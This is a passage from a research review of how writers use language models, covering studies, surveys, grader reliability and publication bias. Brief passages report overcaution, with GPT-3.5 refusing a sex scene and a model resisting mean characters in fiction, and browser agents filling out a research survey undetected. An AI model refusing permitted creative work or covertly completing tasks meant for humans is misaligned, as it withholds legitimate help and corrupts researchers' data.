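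Triantafyllou replied that she had understood the project as research on a new tool and had not known about the copyrighted material. Wole Talabi, another participant, said the project had left him with "a deep hatred for AI slop and LLMs". The novelist Vajra Chandrasekera called taking part a mistake, but did not blame writers who had since stopped supporting AI.

Critics pointed to a section of the 2022 paper on where Wordcraft's suggestions came from. It names three participants who were worried about this, including Parrish, who searched the web for each suggestion before using it, in case it was plagiarized. The section doesn't show that all 13 writers knew how Google had trained the model, and one unnamed participant told Engadget that the company had not explained how the technology worked.

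The episode also affects how to read later research. Ippolito and colleagues named their participants because a writer's opinion of a tool makes more sense alongside their published work. After August 2026, writers may be less willing to join a study that names them, or to admit in any setting that they use AI.

### Seventeen writers and thirty stories

In 2023, Chakrabarty and colleagues studied 17 less established writers, all students on master's programmes in creative writing at five American universities. Some had taught short-story workshops or would soon submit a first novella, but most were not yet established authors. The paper's title calls them "emerging writers", while the published abstract refers to "professional writers" and gives a sample size of 30, which is the number of stories they wrote. Five of the writers wrote three stories each, half the total.

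Participants had three hours and earned $90 for each story. They gave GPT-3.5 a genre and a plot, received a complete first draft, and could then change it by hand or ask for help in a chat window. They made between 4 and 115 requests per story. The researchers sorted the requests into planning, translating and reviewing, the three activities in Flower and Hayes's model. Most fell under translating, which in this study included rewriting.

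In half of the stories, writers kept less than 35% of GPT-3.5's first draft. Of the ten later answers they kept most fully, nine were for translating (putting ideas into words), such as a richer description or a better alternative to the name Suzanne. Seven of the ten they kept least were for planning.

Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that the model helped more with translating and reviewing than with planning. Their measure is biased against planning, though, because it counts shared wording. For example, one writer asked the model why a dog and its owner might become estranged. A writer could use the answer without copying its wording. The interface also had ready-made requests for new paragraphs, imagery, dialogue and feedback, but none for planning.

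The participants' comments are better support. They all valued the feedback, and one found GPT-3.5 most helpful "as an editing tool rather than as an idea generator". Most said the model had helped them write a better story at least somewhat, while 21.4% said it had hardly helped. That percentage matches 3 of 14 answers or 6 of 28, but no whole number out of 17 people or 30 stories, so some answers were probably missing.

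### Why writers turn help down

The students used a different company's model, GPT-3.5, but many of their complaints matched those of Google's Wordcraft writers. GPT-3.5 relied on clichés and often ended stories with a lesson. It made one writer's alligators sad and remorseful, and the writer had to ask for neutral ones. It also refused to write a sex scene. Michelle Taransky, one of the Wordcraft poets, had likewise found it hard to get LaMDA to make characters mean.

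Both research teams suspect the extra training that makes models safe and agreeable. A model trained not to offend anyone in conversation may also avoid cruelty, ambiguity and unhappy endings in fiction. This explanation is plausible, but neither team compared the same model with and without that training. Joseph Mosconi, another Wordcraft participant, preferred smaller and older models such as GPT-2 because their mistakes gave him ideas.

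A better model could resolve all of these complaints, but not the objection of one student, who pointed out that writers take on the difficulty of writing because they enjoy it and asked whether easier and faster was "necessarily better". Another student said that a story with contributions from AI was no longer writing. *Preserving Writer Values in AI Writing Assistance Tools* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar preliminary finding, that writers decide whether and how to use AI mainly by how it affects authentic self-expression and their love of the process. Saving time may not benefit someone who writes for those reasons.

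Writers want to control different parts of the writing process depending on what they write. Reza and colleagues interviewed 15 writers from different fields alongside their review of 109 papers. Writers who cared most about content, such as academics, wanted to own the planning, while those who cared most about form, such as creative writers, wanted control over translating (turning ideas into text) and reviewing. An academic might therefore let a model phrase an argument but not choose it, and a novelist might accept a plot idea from a model but not its sentences.

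These preferences come from the 15 interviews. The 109 papers show what kinds of tools researchers have built, not what writers want, and nearly all the searching for them was done in one computing library. Earlier studies that Reza and colleagues cite give the division mixed support. In one, story writers insisted on putting their ideas into words themselves, which is consistent with the interviews. In another, some writers felt that AI most threatened their ownership when it generated ideas, because they saw struggling with writer's block as part of being a writer.

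Chakrabarty and colleagues' fiction writers seem to contradict the pattern, since they asked for help mostly with translating. But a writer who requests five versions of a sentence and takes two words from one of them is still in control of everything that reaches the page. One student described being "pretty possessive" about prose and so did little work in the box that held the model's draft. The study also paid participants to explore GPT-3.5, so they may have asked for things they would never want in their own time.

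### A survey of 1,481 writers

Small studies like these can't show how common such attitudes are. Gotham Ghostwriters' *A.I. and the Writing Profession* (2025) is a larger survey, completed by 1,190 writing professionals and 291 fiction authors in August and September 2025. The ghostwriting agency paid for it, and Josh Bernoff, who writes books on writing, designed and analysed it. The professionals included content marketers, journalists, ghostwriters and editors. Their average age was 51, and about two thirds were women.

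Gotham Ghostwriters recruited the respondents through its own network and those of professional associations, publishers and newsletter writers. Bernoff calls this a *non-probability* sample, meaning that nobody drew names at random from a list of all writers. The report gives a margin of error of 3 percentage points for the professionals, but only "if this were a random sample". The invitation on the survey form asked for about 15 minutes to help investigate AI's impact on the profession. People with strong views on AI, in either direction, had the most reason to accept.

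Among the professionals, 61% used AI at least sometimes and 26% used it every day. Use was highest among people who write opinion and expertise pieces for business leaders (84%) and low among journalists (44%) and copy editors (33%). The most common uses were suggesting titles, replacing web search, brainstorming and finding the right word. Of those who used AI, 63% had it generate text that they then edited, and 7% published generated text without much editing. The report once gives that 7% as a share of all professionals, but that share would be about 4% (0.07 × 0.61).

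The report's summary makes the same mistake about productivity when it states that three out of four writing professionals find that AI makes them more productive. Only AI users were asked, and 74% of them said so, which is about 45% of all the professionals in the sample. Another 27% of users saw no significant difference and 2% felt less productive. Fewer users saw a gain in quality, with 43% thinking AI had improved their writing, 49% seeing no difference and 9% thinking it had made their writing worse.

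Fiction authors were more divided, with only 42% using AI at least sometimes and 49% never using it. Those who used it were more enthusiastic than the other professionals. Every nonuser thought it unfair to train AI on their work without permission.

### Novelists in the United Kingdom

A University of Cambridge survey published in November 2025 also covered fiction. The Bookseller reports that 258 authors and 74 people in the book industry took part. The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work entirely* reports that 59% of the novelists said they knew that companies had trained models on their work without permission or payment. Some of those who had lost income lost it from other jobs that support their novel writing. Manthorpe (2025), in *Half of novelists fear AI will replace them entirely, survey finds*, notes that the novelists mostly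 did not use AI themselves.

| | Gotham Ghostwriters: professionals | Gotham Ghostwriters: fiction authors | University of Cambridge: novelists |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,190 | 291 | 258 |
| Use AI at least sometimes | 61% | 42% | a minority |
| Users who feel more productive | 74% | 87% | – |
| Average gain that users report | 31% | 57% | – |
| Users who see better quality | 43% | 60% | – |
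| AI has already cut their income | 40% of freelancers | – | 39% |
| Outlook | 73% expect fewer opportunities for writers | – | 51% think AI is likely to replace their work entirely |

The two groups of fiction writers probably differ. Cambridge surveyed published novelists, many of whom will have spent years on a book. Gotham Ghostwriters' sample included a daily AI user who had edited five chapters and made three book covers in one day. This person seems to self-publish and to benefit from publishing quickly. During the Wordcraft project, Talabi suggested that mass-market authors, such as those who publish through Amazon, might use such a tool to publish faster.

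The two income figures are similar but describe different groups of people, and both depend on respondents knowing why they lost work. A freelancer who loses a client may not know whether the client turned to AI, had a smaller budget or found a cheaper writer. The questions about outlook also differ, since a writer can expect fewer opportunities without expecting to be replaced.

### Do experts gain less than novices?

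Some of the writers who used Wordcraft suggested that it would suit beginners and people writing in a foreign language better than professionals. Wijeratne thought it could help new writers who face an empty page with nothing to say. These views are consistent with several experiments, which found that people with low starting scores gained most from using a model.

This opinion about beginners comes from people who weren't beginners, and none of these studies compared the two groups. The writers in Google's study and the students in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study also judged the help by their own standards. Ordinary readers might rate a story higher because of a suggestion that Liu finds dull, but no readers rated these stories with and without help.

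Self-selection could bias the results either way. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that they attracted writers curious about AI, who may have tried harder than others to make it useful. If so, experienced writers in general would gain even less than these participants did. But Ippolito and colleagues say their sample leaned towards people who already had opinions about AI in creative writing, and some of them may have been looking for faults.

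Writers can also be expert in different things. Ippolito and colleagues' participants broadly agreed that a model helps most when it supplies what the writer lacks, so a skilled stylist who struggles with plots might gain a lot. Writers who knew how language models work were better at getting what they wanted from Wordcraft, but they were also more frustrated by its lack of controls. The interviews suggest why an experienced writer might gain little, but evidence that experts do gain less has to come from the experiments.

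### Do writers who use AI get more done?

The survey supports the claim that most writers who use AI *feel* more productive. A 31% gain in productivity would mean doing the same work in about 24% less time (1 − 1/1.31). That is smaller than the 40% reduction Noy and Zhang measured on short tasks, so it isn't implausible, but the writers guessed the figure and did not time themselves. The Copilot records show no drop in time spent in Word.

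Self-selection matters more here than in the question about experts, because everyone who answered had decided to keep using AI. In a hypothetical group of 100 writers, AI would help 50 and do nothing for the rest. If 45 of the first 50 and 16 of the others used it, there would be 61 users, and 74% of them (45 of 61) would say it helps. Both figures match the survey's, even though AI would help only half of these writers.

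The true share could also be higher, because many nonusers objected to AI on principle and it might have made them faster too. The share would range from 45% if AI would have helped none of these 39 writers to 84% if it would have helped them all. The survey can't narrow that range, and it covers only whether writers would feel more productive.

The 17% of professionals who used AI "rarely" counted as nonusers. They included a copy editor who had tested the tools a few times and found them "unreliable, incomplete, and facile". Leaving out people who tried AI and gave up makes the remaining users look more satisfied.

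The problem is worse for the survey's "advanced" users, who use AI daily and for at least six kinds of task a week. Of these, 92% felt more productive, but few people would use a tool that often if it slowed them down. Their median income was $120,100, compared with $73,400 for nonusers. Gotham Ghostwriters advises writers who use AI less to use it for more tasks, partly on this evidence. But 67% of copy editors were nonusers, compared with 27% of content marketing writers, so the income gap may partly reflect which jobs pay well. Incomes also did not rise steadily with use, since "basic" users earned slightly less than "dabblers", who used AI for fewer tasks.

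The agency Gotham Ghostwriters opened a second survey in 2026 and says on its web page, *AI and the Writing Profession*, that it will publish results early in 2027, with comparisons over time. If the survey follows the same people, it could show whether writers feel more productive after they take up AI than before. With a new sample, satisfaction could rise simply because more of the dissatisfied writers had stopped using AI or stopped answering surveys about it.

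## Limits shared by many of the studies

The writers in the Gotham Ghostwriters survey rated their own productivity and quality. Most experiments use outside judges, who have no stake in the result but often disagree with one another. Unreliable ratings and several other problems affect studies of quite different designs. Some of these problems make a model's help look more valuable than it is, and others hide part of the benefit.

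### How reliable an average grade is

When two people graded the same text in Noy and Zhang's experiment, their grades correlated at 0.44. A grade reflects the grader's taste and attention as well as the text, and averaging several grades cancels out some of that personal part. The *reliability* of an average is the correlation to expect between it and the average from a fresh set of equally many graders. For k graders whose grades correlate at r, the Spearman-Brown formula gives:

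reliability = (k × r) / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With three graders, this is 1.32 / 1.88, or about 0.70. Reaching 0.90 would take about 12 graders per text, which few research budgets allow.

Random disagreement between graders doesn't systematically raise either group's grades, so the gain of about 0.6 grade points needs no correction. But it spreads the grades out, so the same gain is smaller when measured in standard deviations. Noy and Zhang's analysis treats each grader's mark as a separate observation, so the relevant reliability is that of a single mark, 0.44. A gain of 0.45 SD in grades therefore corresponds to roughly 0.68 SD in underlying quality (0.45 / √0.44). A study that averaged many graders' marks would report a larger effect in standard deviations for the same improvement.

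Disagreement also weakens the correlation between a person's grades on two tasks:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of grade 1 × reliability of grade 2)

If both grades are averages of three, a true correlation of 0.60 appears as 0.42, and even perfectly consistent writers would reach only 0.70. The published correlations, 0.41 without ChatGPT and 0.14 with it, compare single grades, which lowers the maximum to 0.44 by the formula. The control group's 0.41 would then correspond to a true correlation of 0.93, which is too high to believe for two different tasks. Noy and Zhang compared grades from the same grader on both pieces, so a grader who likes short sentences would have rewarded the same writer twice.

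The gap between 0.41 and 0.14 is harder to attribute to the graders, since they marked both groups. But when many people submit nearly the same ChatGPT draft, differences between graders account for more of the variation in grades.

Noy and Zhang paid graders up to $8 extra for agreeing with others who saw the same texts. This discourages careless marking, but it also gives graders a reason to choose the score they expect others to give, which could lower the scores of unusual press releases.

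### Readers, experts and AI graders

When a study's graders share a taste, adding more graders of the same kind doesn't correct for it. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, showed the same pairs of texts to 28 people with graduate training in creative writing and 516 other college-educated readers. Each pair had an excerpt by a trained writer and one by a model such as GPT-4o, both imitating a famous author. The readers didn't know which was which. When the models worked from ordinary prompts, the experts strongly preferred the human writing, while the general readers leaned towards the models on quality, choosing them 50% to 62% of the time, depending on the model.

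The general readers also hardly agreed with one another. *Kappa*, a measure of agreement, is 0 when people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. For writing quality, it was 0.41 among experts and 0.08 among general readers. If each side is chosen about half the time, two experts would pick the same text about 70% of the time and two general readers about 54%. If kappa is treated as a correlation, a study would need about 27 general readers per text to match the reliability of Noy and Zhang's three graders.

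Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) report a similar split in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*. Experts preferred human writing in 82.7% of cases, while 131 lay judges consistently preferred AI writing. The contest seems to be largely the same one, with 28 experts and 50 imitated authors, so the paper adds little independent confirmation.

A table in *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) suggests that the pattern holds more widely. Literary experts preferred human texts in both of the listed studies that used expert judges, and average readers preferred AI texts in the two that used average readers. But the studies also differed in who wrote the human texts, and professionals wrote the ones the experts preferred. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon's comparison avoids this problem because both groups judged the same texts.

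Experiments judged by ordinary readers, such as Doshi and Hauser's, may report larger gains than literary experts would have found. This isn't necessarily an error, because the right judges depend on who the writing is for. Ordinary readers are suitable judges of an eight-sentence story for teenagers, but a student hoping to publish in a literary magazine has to please an editor.

AI graders have a more worrying bias. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected ratings of 100 stories from Reddit and 100 by five recent models, without telling the judges the source of each story. People rated the two sets almost equally creative, with averages of 3.16 out of 5 for the human stories and 3.27 for the AI stories. An AI judge gave the human stories an average of 4.90 and every AI story a 5.

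Among the human stories, the AI judge's creativity rankings were only weakly related to people's (a rank correlation of 0.23, where 1 means the same order), and its surprise rankings were unrelated to theirs (0.01). The judge's creativity scores correlated most strongly with how detailed a story was. However, nearly all its scores were at the top of the scale, so it could hardly have ranked the stories well. Tutone and colleagues also tested only one AI judge, and a finer scale or another model might do better.

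AI graders do better on essays and office documents. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B's agreement with human overall grades was about 0.6 on weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more. The model graded mechanical features too strictly, and the paper recommends using a small set of human-graded essays to measure and correct such errors. In *GDPval* (2025), an automated grader agreed with experts on workplace tasks 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time.

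An AI grader can agree well with human graders on average and still be unfair to one group in an experiment. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that automated essay scoring favours text by GPT models over human text. If one group's essays contain ChatGPT's sentences, a grader with this bias would exaggerate ChatGPT's benefit. Human graders can share some of this preference. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), all three human readers of Korean essays gave every model's essays a higher average score than the students' essays, though they ranked the models differently and agreed less on creativity than on total scores.

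Lira and colleagues addressed the problem by checking GPT-4o's scores against human readers' choices. The advantage from practising with AI appeared smaller in the readers' choices than in GPT-4o's scores. Such a check takes far less work than having people grade everything.

### Control groups that use AI anyway

In Noy and Zhang's experiment, 10% to 20% of the control group used ChatGPT. This makes the tool look less useful, because part of its benefit goes to the group that is supposed to be without it. If using ChatGPT saves 17 minutes and 80% of the people offered it use it, the measured saving is:

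17 × (0.80 − share of the control group using it)

When people in the control group also use a language model, a study underestimates how much time the model saves. Noy and Zhang found that access to ChatGPT saved 11 minutes. If 15% of their control group used it, the measured saving would have dropped to 8 minutes with a third using it, and to zero with 80%, when both groups would have used it equally, even though ChatGPT would be just as fast. Researchers can correct for this only if they know how many people in the control group used a model.

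Estimates of the share of online workers' summaries written with LLM help range from about a third to 46%. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, summarized medical abstracts, and 33% to 46% of their summaries showed signs of LLM help. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) describes a similar task done by 168 people on Prolific in July 2023. A program classified 55% of the summaries by workers who had copied text as AI-written, and 9% of the summaries by those who had not. Since 53% of the workers had copied text, about a third of all the summaries looked AI-written (0.53 × 0.55 + 0.47 × 0.09).

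In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) looked for LLM use in a five-minute survey about drones in summer 2025. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk, mainly for copying the survey's text and pasting in long answers from elsewhere. The Prolific figure is 4 people out of 50, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 19%. The rate is probably higher in writing experiments, because summarizing an abstract or writing a press release is more tedious than answering a few questions about drones.

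Asking people whether they used AI isn't enough to detect it. In Xu and Malkin's study, nobody on Prolific admitted using it, not even those the researchers had flagged. One participant pasted in an answer with the words "Ask ChatGPT" still attached, then deleted those words before submitting.

Asking participants beforehand not to use AI may deter them. The share flagged for AI use on Prolific fell from 8% to zero, though a difference of four people could be due to chance. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk seemed to reduce LLM use, but 29.4% of participants then gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question.

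Programs that operate a web browser for the user make AI use harder to detect. In February 2026, Perplexity's agent completed the basic survey in all ten attempts when told simply to fill it out. Claude's completed it in five and left no trace of typing or pasting, while Gemini's always refused. Claude's agent also refused whenever the survey asked for answers without AI, so asking may deter some agents as well as some people.

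Secret use can make the tool look either less useful or more useful. People who have just practised with ChatGPT may be more tempted than others to use it on an unassisted test, and their higher scores would then look like learning. Lira and colleagues restricted copying and pasting during their test, which makes this less likely, but someone could still retype an answer from a phone.

### Short tasks and first-time users

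Most of the experiments measure less than an hour's work, because researchers need tasks that participants can finish and judges can compare. Such short tasks usually overstate time savings, because they leave out the checking and waiting involved in ordinary work. *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity* (Coupé and Wu, 2025) reports a pooled productivity gain of 17% across many kinds of work, with some evidence of larger gains in experiments than in studies without random assignment. That difference is consistent with short tasks overstating the savings, although the two kinds of study differ in many other ways.

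How participants are paid can matter as much as length. Noy and Zhang paid bonuses for good text and let people finish quickly. As they point out, office workers hope for promotion and may want to look hard-working or develop a recognizable style. A fast, generic draft doesn't help them do either.

For other outcomes, the direction of the bias is unknown. A single session can't show whether people get better at prompting, stop checking the output or lose interest in writing. The Copilot experiment lasted up to six months but didn't measure any of these.

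Studying first-time users can bias results either way. Enjoyment may be high because the tool is new, while time savings may be low because people don't yet know how to use it. Follow-up surveys help, but they can be hard to interpret. In Noy and Zhang's surveys, ChatGPT's effects on worry and excitement about AI may have faded because the novelty wore off or, as they also suggest, because awareness of ChatGPT grew so fast that the control group caught up.

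Later experiments can recruit people who already know the tools. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) studied more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, who rated their familiarity with AI at 3.62 out of 5 on average. Everyone in the AI groups practised with their assigned model first. Access to a model still raised grades from 3.32 to 3.91 out of 7, and people worked considerably faster. So novelty can't explain the whole benefit early experiments found, though it may still explain much of the enjoyment.

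### A large effect from six people

An average from a very small group can mean little. The pilot study *Exploring the Effects of Generative AI Assistance on Writing Self-Efficacy* compared four Korean undergraduates who had full AI help with two who had no AI. Their confidence averaged 82.2 and 61.8 out of 100, respectively. This is an effect of 1.23 SD, but its confidence interval runs from −0.60 to 3.07, which includes zero.

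The reported standard deviation of the confidence scores for the two people without AI is 24.0. The standard deviation of two numbers is the distance between them divided by √2, so their scores were about 34 points apart, at roughly 45 and 79. The higher scorer was almost as confident as the average person with full AI help. Nearly the whole effect therefore comes from the lower scorer, who was used to writing with AI and struggled without it.

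That participant raises a problem that a bigger sample wouldn't solve. When someone who normally writes with ChatGPT has to work without it, the session measures the effect of losing a familiar tool, not what writing is like for people who always work unaided. The paper suggests recording beforehand how much participants rely on AI and balancing the groups accordingly.

The study's strict procedure also reduced its sample. Students had to keep their cameras on for a 100-minute session, which makes secret AI use harder, but the researchers excluded 8 of their 21 recruits for not attending or not following the rules. If people who dislike being watched are also less confident writers, the remaining group of 13 is unrepresentative as well as small.

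The precision of a simple comparison depends mainly on the size of the groups. For a modest effect, the 95% confidence interval extends about this far on either side of the estimate:

margin in SD ≈ 2.8 / √(people per group)

| People per group | Margin |
|---|---|
| 18 | 0.65 |
| 30 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.28 |
| 200 | 0.20 |

The brain-recording study by Kosmyna and colleagues had 18 people per group, and the week-long study by Liu and colleagues had about 30. Groups this small are usually not enough to detect a creativity gain of 0.27 SD, the pooled estimate from Holzner and colleagues. Measuring people's starting level, as Noy and Zhang did with their first task, reduces the margin of error.

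Small studies miss real effects and exaggerate the ones they detect. Only results larger than the margin of error are statistically significant, so with 30 people per group and a true effect of 0.27 SD, every significant result in the expected direction will be nearly double the true effect or more. This exaggeration matters more because non-significant results are harder to find.

### Studies that nobody publishes

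Journals and researchers often prefer clear, positive results. If studies that find little stay unpublished, the average of the published ones will be too high. Meta-analysts check for this with a *funnel plot*, which plots each study's effect against its precision. Large studies should cluster near the average, and small ones should scatter evenly on both sides. A gap where small studies with weak results would be expected suggests that some are missing.

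Holzner and colleagues found no such gap in the 21 comparisons of people with and without AI help, and their correction left the estimate of 0.27 SD unchanged. They had only six comparisons for diversity, too few to run the test.

For the 100 comparisons between people and models working alone, the correction for missing studies added 24 hypothetical studies and moved the average from −0.05 to 0.36, in the models' favour. It seems unlikely that researchers left two dozen results favouring AI unpublished. More probably, the small and large studies tested different tasks and models, which can also make a funnel plot lopsided. The paper lists 52 of the 100 comparisons as coming from a single publication. The correction can mislead when the existing studies differ this much.

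The evidence of selective publication is stronger in education. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning* combines 1,840 effects from 67 meta-analyses and finds severe publication bias and extreme differences between studies. *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT* reaches its conclusion by reanalysing the studies behind Wang and Fan's retracted meta-analysis. But statistical adjustment can't correct the data errors reported in *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025)*, so the reanalysis is also weak evidence.

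*Preregistration*, in which researchers publish their hypotheses, main outcomes and planned analysis before they see the data, helps with part of the problem. A team that measured novelty, enjoyment and length can't then claim that whichever one improved was its main outcome all along. Registration also leaves a record of studies that are never published. If Lippens and Van der Linden publish nothing about their summer 2026 trial, other researchers can ask what happened.

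Noy and Zhang preregistered their experiment, as did Merali. However, a journal may still reject a preregistered study because its results are uninteresting, the research question may still be vague, and people in the control group may still use ChatGPT. Readers also have to compare the paper with the plan. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon make this easier by listing where they departed from their plan.

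### When the tested model is out of date

Most of the early results concern GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which the models of late 2026 far surpass. Comparing old studies with new ones is a poor way to measure the effect of better models, because the tasks, participants and judges changed too. For instance, Holzner and colleagues found a creativity gain of 0.59 SD in studies with GPT-3.5 and only 0.09 SD in studies with GPT-4. Many of the GPT-3.5 results come from Lee and Chung's gift and toy tasks, on which a model helps a lot, so the difference doesn't show that GPT-3.5 is better.

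A better test varies only the model. Merali randomly assigned professionals to use one of 13 models or none. Each year of model progress was associated with an 8% reduction in task time. If the same rate applied to Noy and Zhang's tasks, people who needed 16 minutes with ChatGPT would need about 11 or 12 with a model four years newer (16 × 0.92⁴).

That projection is shaky. The result was only just statistically significant (p ≈ 0.04), and the yearly improvement could be anything from almost zero to about 15%. Merali's analysis also treats people without AI as if they had a model from November 2022, so part of the apparent progress could be the benefit of having any model at all.

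Merali had experts grade the quality of the models' own answers to the analytical and writing tasks. The grade rose by about half a point for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model, and the best models scored above 6 out of 7. People working with a model averaged about 4.35, whichever model they used. They improved the weaker models' work and apparently made the strongest models' work worse.

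Merali concludes that users limited quality, but the averages can't show how. Users may have spoiled good drafts or never given the model the whole task. They also earned the full bonus with a grade of 5, so they had no financial reason to aim for a 6 or 7.

The cap may not apply to every kind of writing. In an earlier, similar experiment with 300 professional translators, reported in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024), a tenfold increase in computing power made people 12.3% faster and raised their grades by 0.18 SD. Translators can paste in a complete source text, so little depends on how well they explain the job. The time taken fell by 21.1% for the slower translators and 4.9% for the faster ones.

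In the same paper, Merali estimates that Noy and Zhang would have found a saving of about 55% instead of 40% if they had used the largest model of 2024. Nobody has tested the estimate's assumption that better models help with press releases in the same proportion as with translations.

The writing a model can produce by itself should change most. After Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon trained GPT-4o further on each author's complete works, the experts who had rejected the prompted texts preferred the AI's writing about 58% of the time, and general readers did so about 70% of the time. Complaints about GPT-3.5's clichés are therefore weak evidence about current tools. Factual mistakes like those in the Dutch business letters should also be rarer, though users may check less carefully when they seldom find one.

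Variety is less certain to improve with stronger models. In Padmakumar and He's study, essays became more alike when people wrote with the model that had more training, and Jo and Raghavan still found convergence with GPT-5 mini. A stronger model could offer each writer something different, but many people asking for the same thing may still get similar answers.

Findings about effort, ownership and skill depend more on what people do than on how good the model is. Someone who approves a finished draft has made few decisions about it, however good it is. A model trained on a novelist's own books might write in a voice the novelist recognizes, but the novelist might still not feel like the author. Better models could improve writers' skill by giving them better examples to learn from, but could also weaken it by giving them more reason not to write their own first drafts. An experiment like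 Merali's could test the effect on skill by adding a later task that everyone does without a model.
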